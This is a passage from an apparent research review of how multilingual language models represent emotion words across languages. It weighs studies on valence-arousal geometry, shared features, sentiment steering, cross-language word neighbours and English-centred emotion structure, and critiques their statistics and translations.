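### The circle and the sentiment direction

The valence direction appears in more than one model family. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a layout like Russell's circle in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and in two sizes of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used English texts with 27 emotion labels, including pride, embarrassment and remorse, and computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the average for neutral texts. They then looked for the combinations of principal components that best matched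 the model's own valence and arousal ratings of the 27 label words. Along these two axes, joy and gratitude were opposite sadness and grief, and excitement and anger were far from relief.

The circle is rough, since the emotions' distances from its centre typically vary by a quarter to a third of the average distance. The fit to the ratings was close (0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal in Llama), but a close fit is easy to get with only 27 points and several components to combine. The better test used human ratings of 44,728 English words, where the correlation was 0.71 for the valence axis and only 0.23 for the arousal axis. Sun and colleagues attribute the low figure to the fact that arousal depends on context, which a single word doesn't have. Their results support the idea that different developers' models arrive at similar layouts, but they didn't test whether one model has the same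 layout in two languages, because all the texts were English.

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, compared languages, but only on sentiment, which reduces valence to positive and negative. For each language, they averaged a model's hidden states for very positive words and for very negative words, then subtracted one average from the other to get a sentiment direction. The English and Javanese directions had a cosine similarity of 0.983 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.968 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.912 in Qwen3 4B. These similarities are striking because the two languages are unrelated and Javanese has little text online.

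But the word lists were machine-translated from English, and the translated words kept their English valence scores. If Javanese speakers feel differently from English speakers about some kind of politeness, this method could not detect the difference. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge this and call the resulting universality "mathematical rather than cultural".

The cosines may also be inflated. To steer the models, Laurent and colleagues kept only the numbers in the direction that a classifier had used to tell positive words from negative ones. In Qwen, this cut the direction's length from a peak of about 1,150 to under 50. Nearly all of the length was in numbers the classifier didn't need, and the largest numbers in a vector dominate its cosine similarity. Some of those numbers may repeat sentiment information the classifier already had. Others may be outsized dimensions like the ones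 Timkey and van Schijndel found, in which case a similarity of 0.97 would be much weaker evidence about sentiment than it looks.

### Shared features in English and Chinese

Two languages could have similar directions without using the same features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, looked at the features directly, with sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They chose 26 emotion categories, considerably more than the usual six, and built a separate emotion space for each language:

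1. For each emotion, they collected words that people associate with its name, from large databases in which volunteers see a word and write down three others.
2. They ran the words through the model and kept the ten whose features were most similar to those of the emotion's name.
3. They counted every feature that any of these words activated as part of that emotion.
4. They merged the features of all 26 emotions into one list for English and another for Chinese.

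They then tested whether the features could predict how people rate words for valence and arousal, using existing ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They trained a large set of small decision trees on all the features, only those on both lists, or only those on neither. The features on both lists predicted the ratings about as well as the complete set, and significantly better than the features on neither. This held in both models, at several layers, and when they trained the trees on one language and tested them on the other. The result strongly supports the universalist view, because the features specific to one language seem to add almost nothing.

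However, the lists are very long. At the layer of Gemma that Wu and colleagues used for their main analysis, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, and each list includes about half of them (8,249 for English and 7,947 for Chinese). Many of these features probably respond to spelling, grammar or another sense of a word rather than to emotion, since a feature had to respond only once, however weakly, to be listed. Two random lists of this length would also share many features. The "random" row below gives the number of shared features expected by chance, and the last row gives the shared features as a percentage of those on at least one list.

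| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 features | 9th layer | 20th layer | 31st layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English list | 8,249 | 4,595 | 2,437 |
| Chinese list | 7,947 | 3,789 | 1,252 |
| On both lists | 5,662 | 2,899 | 754 |
| On both lists if random | 4,001 | 1,063 | 186 |
| Shared, as a percentage | 54% | 53% | 26% |

At the 9th layer, the overlap is only 1.4 times chance. In the later layers the lists are shorter, and the overlap rises to 2.7 and then 4.1 times chance, which is better evidence for sharing than the main analysis provides. The percentages fall at the 31st layer, as the semantic hub hypothesis predicts if late layers return to a particular language, but shorter lists also overlap less by chance. In Llama, the percentage falls from 54% to 41% and then 26%, with no peak in the middle.

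The comparison with features on neither list is also a weaker test than it seems. Those features responded to none of several hundred words, so some may hardly respond to single words at all and would predict any property of words badly. A harder control would use feature lists of the same length, built from words for kitchen tools or weather. If those lists predicted valence almost as well, the shared features would reflect word meaning in general.

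The study's results also depend on its Chinese names for the emotions. For "disgust" the researchers used 厌烦, which is closer to being fed up, and for "awe" 敬重, which is closer to deep respect. Their word for "entrapment", 陷阱, means a trap or pitfall, not a feeling. Better translations might well increase the overlap, so these word choices may have led the study to underestimate how much the languages share.

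### Why prediction gets worse between languages

In Wu and colleagues' tests, a predictor trained on one language did worse on the other than on its own. They suggest that this may reflect a mixture of universal and culture-specific emotion, which is possible, but there are also more mundane explanations.

One is that the two groups followed different rating procedures. The English raters scored arousal from 1 to 9 and the Chinese raters from 0 to 4. Wu and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, which aligns the ends of the scales but doesn't correct for differences in what people took "arousal" to mean. The groups may also differ in how readily they give extreme scores to unpleasant words. A predictor trained on one group's ratings can learn that group's habits, which will help it predict how the same group rated other words but not how the other group rated them.

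Noise and translation could have a similar effect. A word without context often has several meanings, and its translation may share only one of them. Gemma and Llama were also trained on far more English than Chinese, so their features may represent Chinese words less precisely.

It would help to know how closely English and Chinese ratings of the same words agree. If they correlated at 0.8, even a perfect predictor of the English ratings would reach only 0.8 on the Chinese ones. If a model came close to that limit, disagreement between the ratings would explain most of its shortfall on the Chinese ones. If it fell far short, something else about the model would have to explain the rest, and that need not be cultural. The gap between a model's English and Chinese scores is therefore poor evidence against a shared space, or that the model has learned a cultural difference.

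### Steering from one language to another

The best evidence for a shared code comes from interventions. Laurent and colleagues computed a sentiment direction from English words alone and added it to Gemma 3 4B while the model continued neutral sentences in 11 languages. They counted a continuation as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language. The success rate was 95% in English, 91% in German, 87% in Chinese and 82% in Indonesian. An English vector probably could not do this in Chinese unless the model represented good and bad in much the same way in both languages.

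The effect was much weaker in languages with little training text, with success rates of 55% in Hausa, 38% in Javanese and 26% in Sundanese. This was partly because the model often switched to another language, as it did in about a third of the Javanese texts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the Javanese success rate was under 5% even though the English and Javanese directions had a cosine similarity of 0.968, so high similarity doesn't guarantee that two directions are interchangeable in practice.

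Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to shift hidden states within the emotion space so that the model would name a chosen emotion when asked about a text, while otherwise changing the hidden states as little as possible. In Llama, the share of texts that got the chosen label rose from 9% to 83% in English and from 8% to 84% in the other languages. Hindi had the lowest rates, at 67% in Llama and 46% in Ministral. The success rates depend heavily on the settings. For fear in the Hindi stories, the rate was 100% when the network worked with three directions, 22% with fifteen and 81% with twenty. Because the training rewarded the label itself, a high rate shows that researchers can make the model call a Hindi story fearful, but not that fear lies near the same emotions in Hindi as in English.

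Wu and colleagues steered two models using the features most characteristic of each emotion. They asked the models to write sentences with each of 400 neutral English words, such as "conduct", and scored the sentences with a separate classifier. Stronger steering raised the score for the intended emotion, for all six basic emotions and in both models. For the rest of the 26 emotion categories, they give only examples, three of them in Chinese. The captions conflict on whether the Chinese examples used Chinese or English vectors. If the vectors were English, these examples would be direct evidence of a shared emotion space.

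In one of the Chinese examples, Gemma answers as an elderly scientist who has just received the Nobel Prize. Without steering, the scientist feels joy and satisfaction. When Wu and colleagues steer Gemma towards confusion, the scientist feels overwhelmingly lonely, with nobody to understand the pain. One example proves very little, but it shows how steering can change the valence as intended and still produce the wrong emotion.

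### Agreement on valence and disagreement on shame

A model could do well on nearly every test in this section even if it had learned a large cultural difference. Suppose it had learned the English and Malayalam words for shame exactly as the students in Kollareth and colleagues' study used them. English "shame" would be close to guilt, and *nanakedu* would be nearly unrelated to it. Both words would still be unpleasant, so a valence probe trained on English would classify *nanakedu* correctly, an English sentiment vector would shift Malayalam text in the right direction, and the features that predict valence could be the same in both languages.

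The choice of emotions makes such differences even harder to find. Laurent and colleagues distinguished only positive from negative. Reichman and colleagues included one clearly social emotion, envy, but no pride, shame or guilt. Wu and colleagues included nostalgia, awe, admiration and awkwardness, but no pride, shame or guilt. They also report the overlap between English and Chinese only as an average over all 26 emotions. Sun and colleagues included pride and embarrassment, but only in English. These studies provide good evidence that models share valence between widely used languages, and weaker evidence that they share arousal. They provide almost no evidence either way on shame and pride.

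If languages share the overall layout of emotions, it is reasonable to expect them to share the details too until somebody finds an exception, so a universalist doesn't have to prove sameness one word at a time. Wu and colleagues found that language-specific features did not improve predictions of valence and arousal, but these are the two properties least likely to need such features. Power would be a better test, because it is where frustration and *frustración* differ. The second direction in Reichman and colleagues' space looks like power. They checked whether the order of emotions along this direction stays the same across layers and models, but not across languages.

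The ratings of anger words that Soriano and Ogarkova used would allow an even more direct test. Researchers could train a predictor on the English ratings and apply it to the Spanish words. If the universalist view also holds for the details, the predictor should be as accurate about whether a frustrated person shouts as about whether frustration is unpleasant.

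## The case for language-specific emotion structure that matches human speakers

Nobody appears to have tried that on the ratings of anger words, and few studies of emotion in language models use human data. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) notes that most of this research looks inside the models "without reference to human data", and that the links to psychology it does report concern broad trends. The main exception is a study by Ries and colleagues at Columbia University, which compares hidden states in four languages with what psychologists and linguists have found about their speakers.

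The three models are Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, Ministral-3-8B from the French company Mistral, and Gemma-3-12B from Google. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Ries and colleagues expected Qwen to be the best at Mandarin and Ministral the best at French and Spanish, although the developers don't publish the exact mix of training text.

The emotion words come from people's own descriptions of how they feel. Deas, Perez Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Evaluating Working Emotion Vocabularies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, call such terms "affective states", a much broader group than the usual lists of emotions. Ries and colleagues took the 200 most common ones in each language and shortened each personal narrative to the sentence containing the word and the sentences on either side. A Spanish word is on the list because Spanish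 speakers use it rather than because it translates an English one, which is an advantage over the studies that began with English emotion names. However, masculine and feminine forms count as separate words, so the French and Spanish lists contain fewer different emotions than the English list.

### Agreement with the map of language families

The broadest comparison uses the colexification networks of Jackson and colleagues, which sort 24 emotion concepts into communities separately for each language family. Ries and colleagues assigned their words to these concepts, so that "angry", "annoyed", "furious", "irritated" and "pissed" all count as anger. They then computed a score for each language:

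score = average similarity of word pairs in the same community − average similarity of word pairs in different communities

A high score means that the model's similarities follow the communities. Each language gets one score for the Indo-European communities and one for those of Sino-Tibetan, the family that includes Mandarin. In all three models, English, French and Spanish leaned towards the Indo-European communities more than Mandarin did. Randomly shuffling the community labels gave p-values of 0.011 for Qwen and Gemma and 0.031 for Ministral.

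This is a problem for the strictest universalist view, because if a model arranged emotions identically in every language, no language would match its own family's map more closely than other languages do.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because it only compares how strongly each language favors the Indo-European communities over the Sino-Tibetan ones. With invented numbers, English might score 0.10 on the Indo-European communities and 0.06 on the Sino-Tibetan ones, while Mandarin scores 0.09 and 0.08. The difference between the languages would be in the expected direction, since English favors the Indo-European communities by 0.04 and Mandarin by only 0.01. But Mandarin would still fit those communities better than the ones in its own family, and the p-values can't rule out this possibility. The three models also aren't independent tests, since they share the same passages, maps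 and assignment of words to concepts.

On the other hand, the Sino-Tibetan family also includes Tibetan, Burmese and hundreds of other languages, so its map represents Mandarin only roughly. That makes a match harder to find, and the models may agree with Mandarin speakers more closely than this test can show.

### The neighbours of "frustrated"

For single words, Ries and colleagues listed the five nearest neighbours in the same language. The neighbours of "frustrated", *frustré* and *frustrado* are below, with their cosine similarities. Each model's results come from one layer.

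| | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | annoyed 0.74, irritated 0.72, upset 0.63, angry 0.63, furious 0.62 | vexé (offended) 0.54, énervé (irritated) 0.51, déçue (disappointed) 0.49, désemparé (helpless) 0.49, furieux (furious) 0.49 | desanimado (discouraged) 0.64, desesperado (desperate) 0.60, angustiado (distressed) 0.58, molesto (annoyed) 0.56, decepcionado (disappointed) 0.56 |
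| Ministral 3 | annoyed 0.75, irritated 0.72, disappointed 0.69, angry 0.66, upset 0.65 | vexé 0.60, furieux 0.54, déçu 0.53, déprimé (depressed) 0.53, énervé 0.52 | angustiado 0.65, desanimado 0.64, molesto 0.63, desesperado 0.62, decepcionado 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | annoyed 0.82, irritated 0.79, upset 0.75, disappointed 0.75, angry 0.73 | énervé 0.67, déprimé 0.66, vexé 0.66, écœuré (disgusted) 0.63, furieux 0.63 | angustiado 0.78, desanimado 0.75, desesperado 0.72, agobiado (overwhelmed) 0.70, molesto 0.70 |

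If "annoyed", "irritated", "angry" and "furious" count as anger words, they fill 10 of the 15 English places. In the 15 Spanish places, the only anger word that appears is *molesto*, which fills 3. The Spanish list did include *enojado*, a plain word for "angry", but it isn't among the five nearest in any model.

French fits the pattern less well. Ries and colleagues group it with Spanish, as a language in which frustration is close to feelings of low power. But the anger words *énervé* and *furieux* are among the neighbours of *frustré* in every model, and together they make up 6 of the 15 neighbours. Counting *vexé* as an anger word too raises the total to 9, almost as many as in English.

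French's intermediate position improves the match with human speakers. In the ratings that Soriano and Ogarkova collected, French frustration was also between English and Spanish in its closeness to anger. A simple split between English and the other languages would have fitted the human data less well.

German would be a good next test. In the same ratings, the German word was the least similar to its language's ordinary word for anger, so *frustriert* should have even fewer anger-related neighbours than *frustrado*.

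The lists may not be reliable, because the differences in similarity are often tiny. In Qwen, *déçue*, *désemparé* and *furieux* all round to 0.49, and a different set of twenty passages per word might well change which of them make the list. In both Ministral and Gemma, "frustrated" is also slightly closer to "disappointed" than to "angry", so English frustration is not purely a kind of anger in these models. Drawing new samples of passages and recomputing the lists many times would show which neighbours are stable.

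The contrast is also in the text itself, so finding it doesn't require a large model. Soriano and Ogarkova got a similar result from an automatic thesaurus, which finds words that people use in similar ways. This plausibly explains why systems trained on word use show the same pattern for English and Spanish, and how a model could learn a cultural difference without anyone describing it. French fits this explanation less well, because the thesaurus had no anger words among the five nearest to French *frustration*.

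### The neighbours of "proud"

The second case study compares English "proud" with Mandarin 自豪. Ries and colleagues write that the English neighbours are nearly all positive, whereas the Mandarin lists include negative concepts in all three models. Their own results support this much less well than the text suggests:

| | English "proud" | Mandarin 自豪 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | glad 0.56, accomplished 0.55, happy 0.53, grateful 0.50, excited 0.50 | 骄傲 (proud or arrogant) 0.74, 欣慰 (gratified) 0.55, 荣幸 (honored) 0.49, 高兴 (glad) 0.46, 满足 (satisfied) 0.45 |
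| Ministral 3 | glad 0.65, happy 0.61, honored 0.60, excited 0.60, ashamed 0.59 | 骄傲 0.66, 欣慰 0.53, 荣幸 0.49, 自信 (confident) 0.48, 羞愧 (ashamed) 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 | glad 0.72, grateful 0.69, happy 0.69, honored 0.66, excited 0.66 | 骄傲 0.72, 欣慰 0.69, 荣幸 0.61, 羞愧 0.59, 内疚 (guilty) 0.58 |

Only Gemma shows the contrast the text describes, with "ashamed" and "guilty" in its Mandarin list and no negative words in its English list. Ministral's lists have "ashamed" in fifth place in both languages. Qwen's Mandarin list has no negative words, unless one counts the arrogant sense of 骄傲.

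Even Gemma's contrast is uncertain. The fifth English neighbour of "proud" has a similarity of 0.66, and "ashamed" could have any similarity below that without appearing on the list. It could therefore be closer to "proud" than 羞愧 is to 自豪 in Mandarin (0.59). Opposites often have fairly high similarities because people use them in similar sentences, and pride and shame are both judgments of oneself.

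If the Chinese pattern is genuine, the model with the best Mandarin should show it most clearly. Ries and colleagues expected Qwen to have the best Mandarin, but it shows the contrast least.

The meaning of pride may not differ much between cultures. Ries and colleagues base their human comparison on van Osch and colleagues, who found only limited differences. Wong and Yeung, in *Exploring the meaning of pride and shame in Hong Kong-Chinese*, likewise found broadly similar features for pride in Hong Kong Chinese and American English, with some differences in how people appraise the situation and feel. On this evidence, Qwen's positive Mandarin list could be the most accurate of the three.

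The clearest measured difference is in what people are proud of. In *Individual Pride and Collective Pride*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) classified about 6,000 uses of pride words in Chinese and American blogs and news. In the news, 49% of the American uses were about personal qualities or achievements, compared with 26% of the Chinese ones. Pride in family, friends or hometown made up 32% of the American uses and 42% of the Chinese ones. Pride words were also about six times as frequent in the American blogs as in the Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies to suggest that individual pride may go with negative emotions in Asian cultures, but they did not test this.

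As with the Anthropic stories, an average over a fixed number of passages hides both of these differences. Researchers could instead compute separate vectors for the two kinds of pride and check whether 自豪 is closer to shame when people are proud of themselves.

### Contrasts that remain to be checked

One success and one doubtful case are weak evidence, especially since Ries and colleagues knew the human findings when they chose the words. A stronger study would list many known differences in advance and count how many the models reproduce. Several such differences are available to test.

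Soriano and Ogarkova mention an earlier comparison in which English "despair" was low in arousal and Spanish *desesperación* was high. Ries and colleagues list *desesperado* in the same Qwen group as the Spanish words for "exhausted" and "depressed", which suggests that Qwen treats it as low in arousal. The groups are coarse and don't measure arousal directly, so this is only a hint, but if it held up, Qwen would fail to match Spanish speakers on this word.

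Shame is another obvious candidate for language-specific structure. English speakers in the study by Kollareth and colleagues rated shame and guilt as much more alike than Spanish speakers did. Qwen groups "ashamed" with "guilty" and *avergonzado* with *culpable*, but the English pair could still be much closer together than the Spanish pair. Ries and colleagues must have computed both similarities to build their networks, and comparing them would quickly test whether Qwen reproduces the best-known cultural difference in the field.

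*Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation* (Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, 2025) collected similarity ratings for all 1,596 pairs of 57 emotions from 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.72. English speakers rated some pairs, including guilt and shame, as more alike than Korean speakers did. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each pair received only about 15 ratings per language. Still, the ratings cover complex emotions and are the kind of human data that representational similarity analysis needs for a comparison with models.

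### Translations that share a group

Ries and colleagues next combined all 800 words into one network. At first the words grouped mostly by language. In the middle third of the layers, only 13–27% of translation pairs were in the same community, compared with 5–10% expected by chance.

To correct for this, they used a regression to predict each similarity from the languages of the two words, then subtracted the prediction. If two Spanish words have a similarity of 0.50 and the predicted value is 0.40, the remainder is 0.10. If a Spanish and an English word have a similarity of 0.30 and the predicted value is 0.10, the remainder is 0.20, so the second pair now counts as closer. After this correction, 61–81% of translation pairs shared a community, compared with 16–21% expected by chance. The correction removes whatever all words of a language have in common, which may include culture as well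 as grammar and spelling.

Ries and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode "language-specific affective state relationships between languages". It looks more like evidence for the opposite view, since a shared emotion space would group words with their translations. The figures also fit well with the steering experiments in which an English sentiment vector worked on Chinese text.

The figures may also make the models look slightly better than they are. Two words count as a translation pair if the model itself translates both into the same English word. A model that represents two words alike will tend to translate them alike, so the test is partly circular. Identifying the pairs with an independent dictionary would avoid this.

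These groups are also too large to reveal most cultural differences. A chance rate of 16–21% corresponds to five or six groups of equal size, each with well over a hundred words. One group in Qwen contains "angry", "frustrated" and "sad" along with their French and Spanish translations. "Frustrated" and *frustrado* therefore count as a match, even though the neighbours of "frustrated" are mostly words for anger and those of *frustrado* are mostly words for sadness or anxiety.

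The 19–39% of pairs that end up in different groups would support the language-specific view if they were mostly words such as "shame", whose meaning is known to vary, but would provide little evidence about culture if they were mostly rare words or mistranslations.

### How easily a probe finds valence and arousal

The last part of the study uses the minimum description length probes. Voita and Titov (2020) developed this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* because accuracy can be misleading. They trained one probe to predict the part of speech of each word in a text, and another to predict tags they had assigned to words at random, which a probe can only learn by memorising. At one layer, the accuracies were surprisingly close, at 97% for the real tags and 89% for the random ones. But the real tags had a description length of about 115,000 bits, compared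 with about 717,000 for the random ones.

Ries and colleagues use the version that Voita and Titov call online coding, which retrains the probe after each block of labels and uses it to shorten the next. They looked up the valence and arousal scores in a rated word list for each language, and found that:

- Valence was easier to recover than arousal in every model.
- Mandarin valence was harder to recover than that of the other languages in Ministral, but about as easy as French and Spanish in Qwen and Gemma.

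The second finding fits what they expected from the models' training data.

Each score belongs to a word, so all 20 passages with *frustrado* have the same label. A probe can therefore do fairly well by identifying the word and memorising its score, which takes few bits with at most 200 words per language. Shuffling the scores among the words and rerunning the probes, as in the experiment with random tags, would show how much of the result comes from memorisation.

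The word lists differ a great deal. All scores in this table run from 0 to 1, and the spread is the standard deviation across the study's emotion words.

| | Words in list | Emotion words covered | Valence: average, spread | Arousal: average, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44,728 | 98.5% | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.58, 0.22 |
| Spanish | 14,031 | 80% | 0.46, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.17 |
| French | 2,001,517 | 100% | 0.49, 0.06 | 0.16, 0.03 |
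| Mandarin | 5,512 | 89% | 0.40, 0.21 | 0.57, 0.18 |

Unlike the other three lists, the French list contains no ratings by speakers of the language. Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020) created it for *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*. They translated an English list with Google Translate, copied the English scores, and trained a network to predict those scores from how French words occur in text. They then used the network to rate two million words. In the languages where they could check the results against human ratings, the average correlation was 0.85 for valence and 0.65 for arousal, which is good enough for many purposes, but French was not one of those languages. The method also assumes that a translation has the same emotional value as the original, which is the question here. Ries and colleagues list this among their limitations, although elsewhere they describe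 all four lists as derived from native speakers.

The tiny spread is a separate problem. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of bits needed to send one at a given precision is the logarithm (to base 2) of the spread, plus a constant. English valence scores therefore need log₂(0.35/0.06) ≈ 2.5 bits more per word than the French ones before any probe has learned anything. Unless the scores are first put on a common scale, a comparison of French with the other languages mostly measures that. (The squeeze may come from a few extreme values among the two million entries, many of which Buechel and colleagues say are typos. If so, rescaling would fix the spread, but the scores would still be English in origin.)

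To find out whether English scores suit the other languages, Ries and colleagues had each model translate the emotion words into English and gave the hidden states for the original words the English scores instead. They summarise the effect as

% recovered = (C(xx→en) − C(xx)) / (C(en) − C(xx))

C is the compression, in bits per example. C(xx) is the compression for a language with its own scores, C(xx→en) is for the same language with English scores, and C(en) is for English. If Spanish reached 1.0 bits with its own scores and 1.3 with English ones, and English reached 1.5, the result would be (1.3 − 1.0)/(1.5 − 1.0) = 60%. If C(en) is higher than C(xx), a negative result means that the English scores lowered compression. If C(en) and C(xx) are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage means very little.

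The English scores helped with valence in French and Spanish. The French result can't show whether the models reflect English feelings more than French ones, because both sets of scores originally came from English raters. The Spanish result might show such a difference, but the English scores could also have helped because the English list is larger and covers more of the words.

Mandarin provides the best support for language-specific structure in this part of the study. Adding English scores made almost no difference in Ministral, worsened results in the early and middle layers of Gemma, and generally worsened them in Qwen. If Mandarin emotion words had the same valence as their English translations, the large English list should have helped here too. Bad translations could explain the loss, but they should be least common in Qwen, which was trained on plenty of Mandarin text.

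How easily a probe recovers valence and arousal scores depends on the language, and Ries and colleagues conclude from this that models encode "language-specific valence and arousal structure". But the same result could occur if Ministral arranged Mandarin emotions exactly as it arranges French ones and represented them less precisely. To show a different structure, a probe trained on some Mandarin words would have to correctly predict Mandarin speakers' ratings of other words that English speakers rate differently.

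### Emotion neurons in XLM-R

In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) looked for language differences in single neurons, the individual numbers in a hidden state. They used XLM-R, an older model that covers 100 languages and is built to analyse text rather than write it. They took a version trained on English examples to classify sentences as joy, love, anger, fear, sadness or neutral, and ran it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene.

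Singh and colleagues examined the 768 neurons in the second-to-last layer. They called a neuron "polyglot" if its average activation for an emotion was above 0.5 in all four languages, and "monolingual" if it was high in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot and 35% were monolingual. Polyglot neurons were common for fear and joy and less common for love, the only complex emotion among the labels, as one would expect if basic emotions are more universal than complex ones.

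The split depends on the cutoff, however. A neuron with activations of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.49 is monolingual by this definition, although it behaves almost identically in every language. The correlations between languages, which don't need a cutoff, suggest more sharing than the percentages do. They were 0.94 for Dutch and Slovene, 0.90 for Dutch and Japanese, and still 0.77 for Dutch and Arabic.

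The monolingual neurons may also have little to do with culture. Arabic had 111 of them, Japanese 98 and Slovene 13. Singh and colleagues attribute these differences to each language's distance from English, and suggest that Arabic expressions of anger use idioms that European languages lack. But the model was also worst at recognising emotions in Arabic, scoring 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 in the other languages, so some of the unusual activity in Arabic could come from the model getting the emotion wrong. The study has no human data to separate these explanations, and the researchers did not switch off any neurons to test whether they matter. The study shows that a model can have both shared and language-specific parts, but not that the language-specific parts match how speakers of those languages differ.

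### Words without an English equivalent

All of these tests involve emotions that have at least a rough English name, but some emotions don't have one. Japanese *amae* is the comfortable feeling of depending on someone's indulgence, as a child does with a parent. Portuguese *saudade* is a longing for a person, place or time that is gone or far away. Korean *han* is a lasting mixture of grief and resentment over a wrong that nobody has put right. Soriano and Ogarkova give *amae* and *saudade* as examples of emotion words without a one-word translation.

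Words like *saudade*, which have no single-word English equivalent, would be the hardest test of whether a model has learned emotions from the people who speak the language. A model can represent *frustrado* mostly correctly by treating it like "frustrated" with a small adjustment. A model that relied on English would presumably represent *saudade* as some blend of "longing", "nostalgia" and "missing someone". Researchers could find the blend of English vectors closest to the model's vector for *saudade*, subtract it, and check whether the remainder helps predict how Portuguese speakers rate the word. If it does, the model has learned something about *saudade* that its English vocabulary doesn't supply.

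As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of hidden states for *amae*, *saudade* or *han*. This is partly because of how researchers choose their words. A word without a translation can't be part of a translation pair, and a list that starts in English will never include it. Kwon and colleagues chose their 57 emotions in English first and plan to add Korean ones later. *Do you know "saudade"?* (2022) describes how experts reviewing Brazilian researchers' adaptation of an English set of emotion labels agreed that *saudade* was missing and added it, along with *inveja* (envy). The lists that Ries and colleagues used would include such words automatically if people use them often enough, but the study doesn't cover Portuguese, Japanese or Korean.

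The nearest existing work is *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which is about vocabulary in general. It uses models' word embeddings to estimate how poorly a word matches any word in another language, and these estimates distinguish words that lack a counterpart from ordinary ones. One could check whether *saudade* scores high and *tristeza* (sadness) scores low. That result would show that the model doesn't simply merge *saudade* with an English word, but not whether it represents the meaning correctly.

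Famous examples such as *saudade* also have a drawback, because English writers explain them so often that a model may know them mainly from lists of untranslatable words. A less famous word, such as Greek *stenahoria*, might be a fairer test, as long as researchers first ask Greek speakers what they mean by it.

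## The case that other languages' emotions are modelled on English

A model that learned *saudade* mainly from English explanations could use the word fluently and still relate it to other emotions as an English speaker would. Some researchers think something similar happens with most emotion words, so that models write in dozens of languages but relate emotions to one another in all of them roughly as English speakers do.

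This view is easy to confuse with the universalist view, because both predict that a model's emotion spaces for different languages will look alike. They differ on whose emotions the shared arrangement matches. A model that puts the Malayalam words for shame and guilt close together follows the English pattern rather than the Malayalam one, even if its emotion spaces for the two languages match closely. To tell the two views apart, researchers need data from speakers of both languages, preferably on emotions where the speakers disagree.

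### XLM-RoBERTa and 271 emotions

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, made the original case using small models that analyse text rather than write it. They compared XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model that Singh and colleagues later searched for emotion neurons, with four single-language models, one each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each of 271 emotions, they averaged a model's representations of two phrases, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful". To compare two languages, they used a form of representational similarity analysis, correlating each emotion's distances to the other 270 in one language with the same distances in the other, then averaging the correlations.

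| | Similarity to English in separate models | Similarity to English in the multilingual model | Similarity between the separate and multilingual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Putting the languages into one model made the other three much more similar to English. The last column suggests that they changed more than English did. English emotions kept most of the arrangement they have in the English-only model, while the other three languages lost most of theirs. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotions to English.

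That conclusion assumes that the separate models accurately reflect how Spanish, Chinese and Japanese speakers see emotions, which is doubtful. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, English and Korean speakers' similarity ratings correlated at 0.72. The measures and the languages differ, but it is hard to believe that the correlation between English and Japanese speakers is only 0.06. When Havaldar and colleagues used cosine distance instead, the figures for the separate Spanish and Chinese models fell to −0.22, which would mean that emotions that are close in English tend to be far apart in Spanish. It seems more likely that the small single-language models represented emotions badly, or that a few dimensions with very large values distorted the distances. If so, part of the rise from 0.22 to 0.63 could have occurred because the multilingual model represents Spanish emotions better.

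The separate models also learned from different kinds of text. The English model's text included books, news and stories, for example, and the Chinese model's included encyclopedias, news and question-and-answer pages. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to study models people actually use. Comparing two English-only models trained on different text would have shown how much separate training alone lowers the similarity. The closest comparison is the similarity of 0.76 between the English and multilingual models, but both came from the same company, which may have made them unusually alike.

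Another weakness is that Havaldar and colleagues wrote the phrases in English, a common drawback, and translated them by machine. Native speakers judged a sample of the translations good enough, but the 271 English emotions became only 210 different ones in Chinese, 247 in Spanish and 246 in Japanese. These duplicates can't easily explain the rise in similarity, because the separate and multilingual models received the same phrases.

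Havaldar and colleagues also looked for a known cultural difference by placing English and Japanese pride and shame on axes for valence and arousal. Based on research on people, they expected English pride to be more pleasant and higher in arousal than Japanese pride, and English shame to be more unpleasant than Japanese shame. The valence differences were in the expected direction but small, and English pride was not higher in arousal. They call the result inconclusive.

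### What GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered in Korean

Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem of the separate models by comparing models with people directly. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to rate the similarity of the same pairs of emotions that the English and Korean speakers rated. Each model rated every pair ten times in each language, and the researchers correlated the average ratings with the human ones.

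| | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English prompt | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean prompt | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English prompt | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean prompt | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Even when the models answered in Korean, their ratings were closer to those of English speakers than to those of Korean speakers. This is the most direct evidence for the English-centred view, because it shows which group of people the models resemble.

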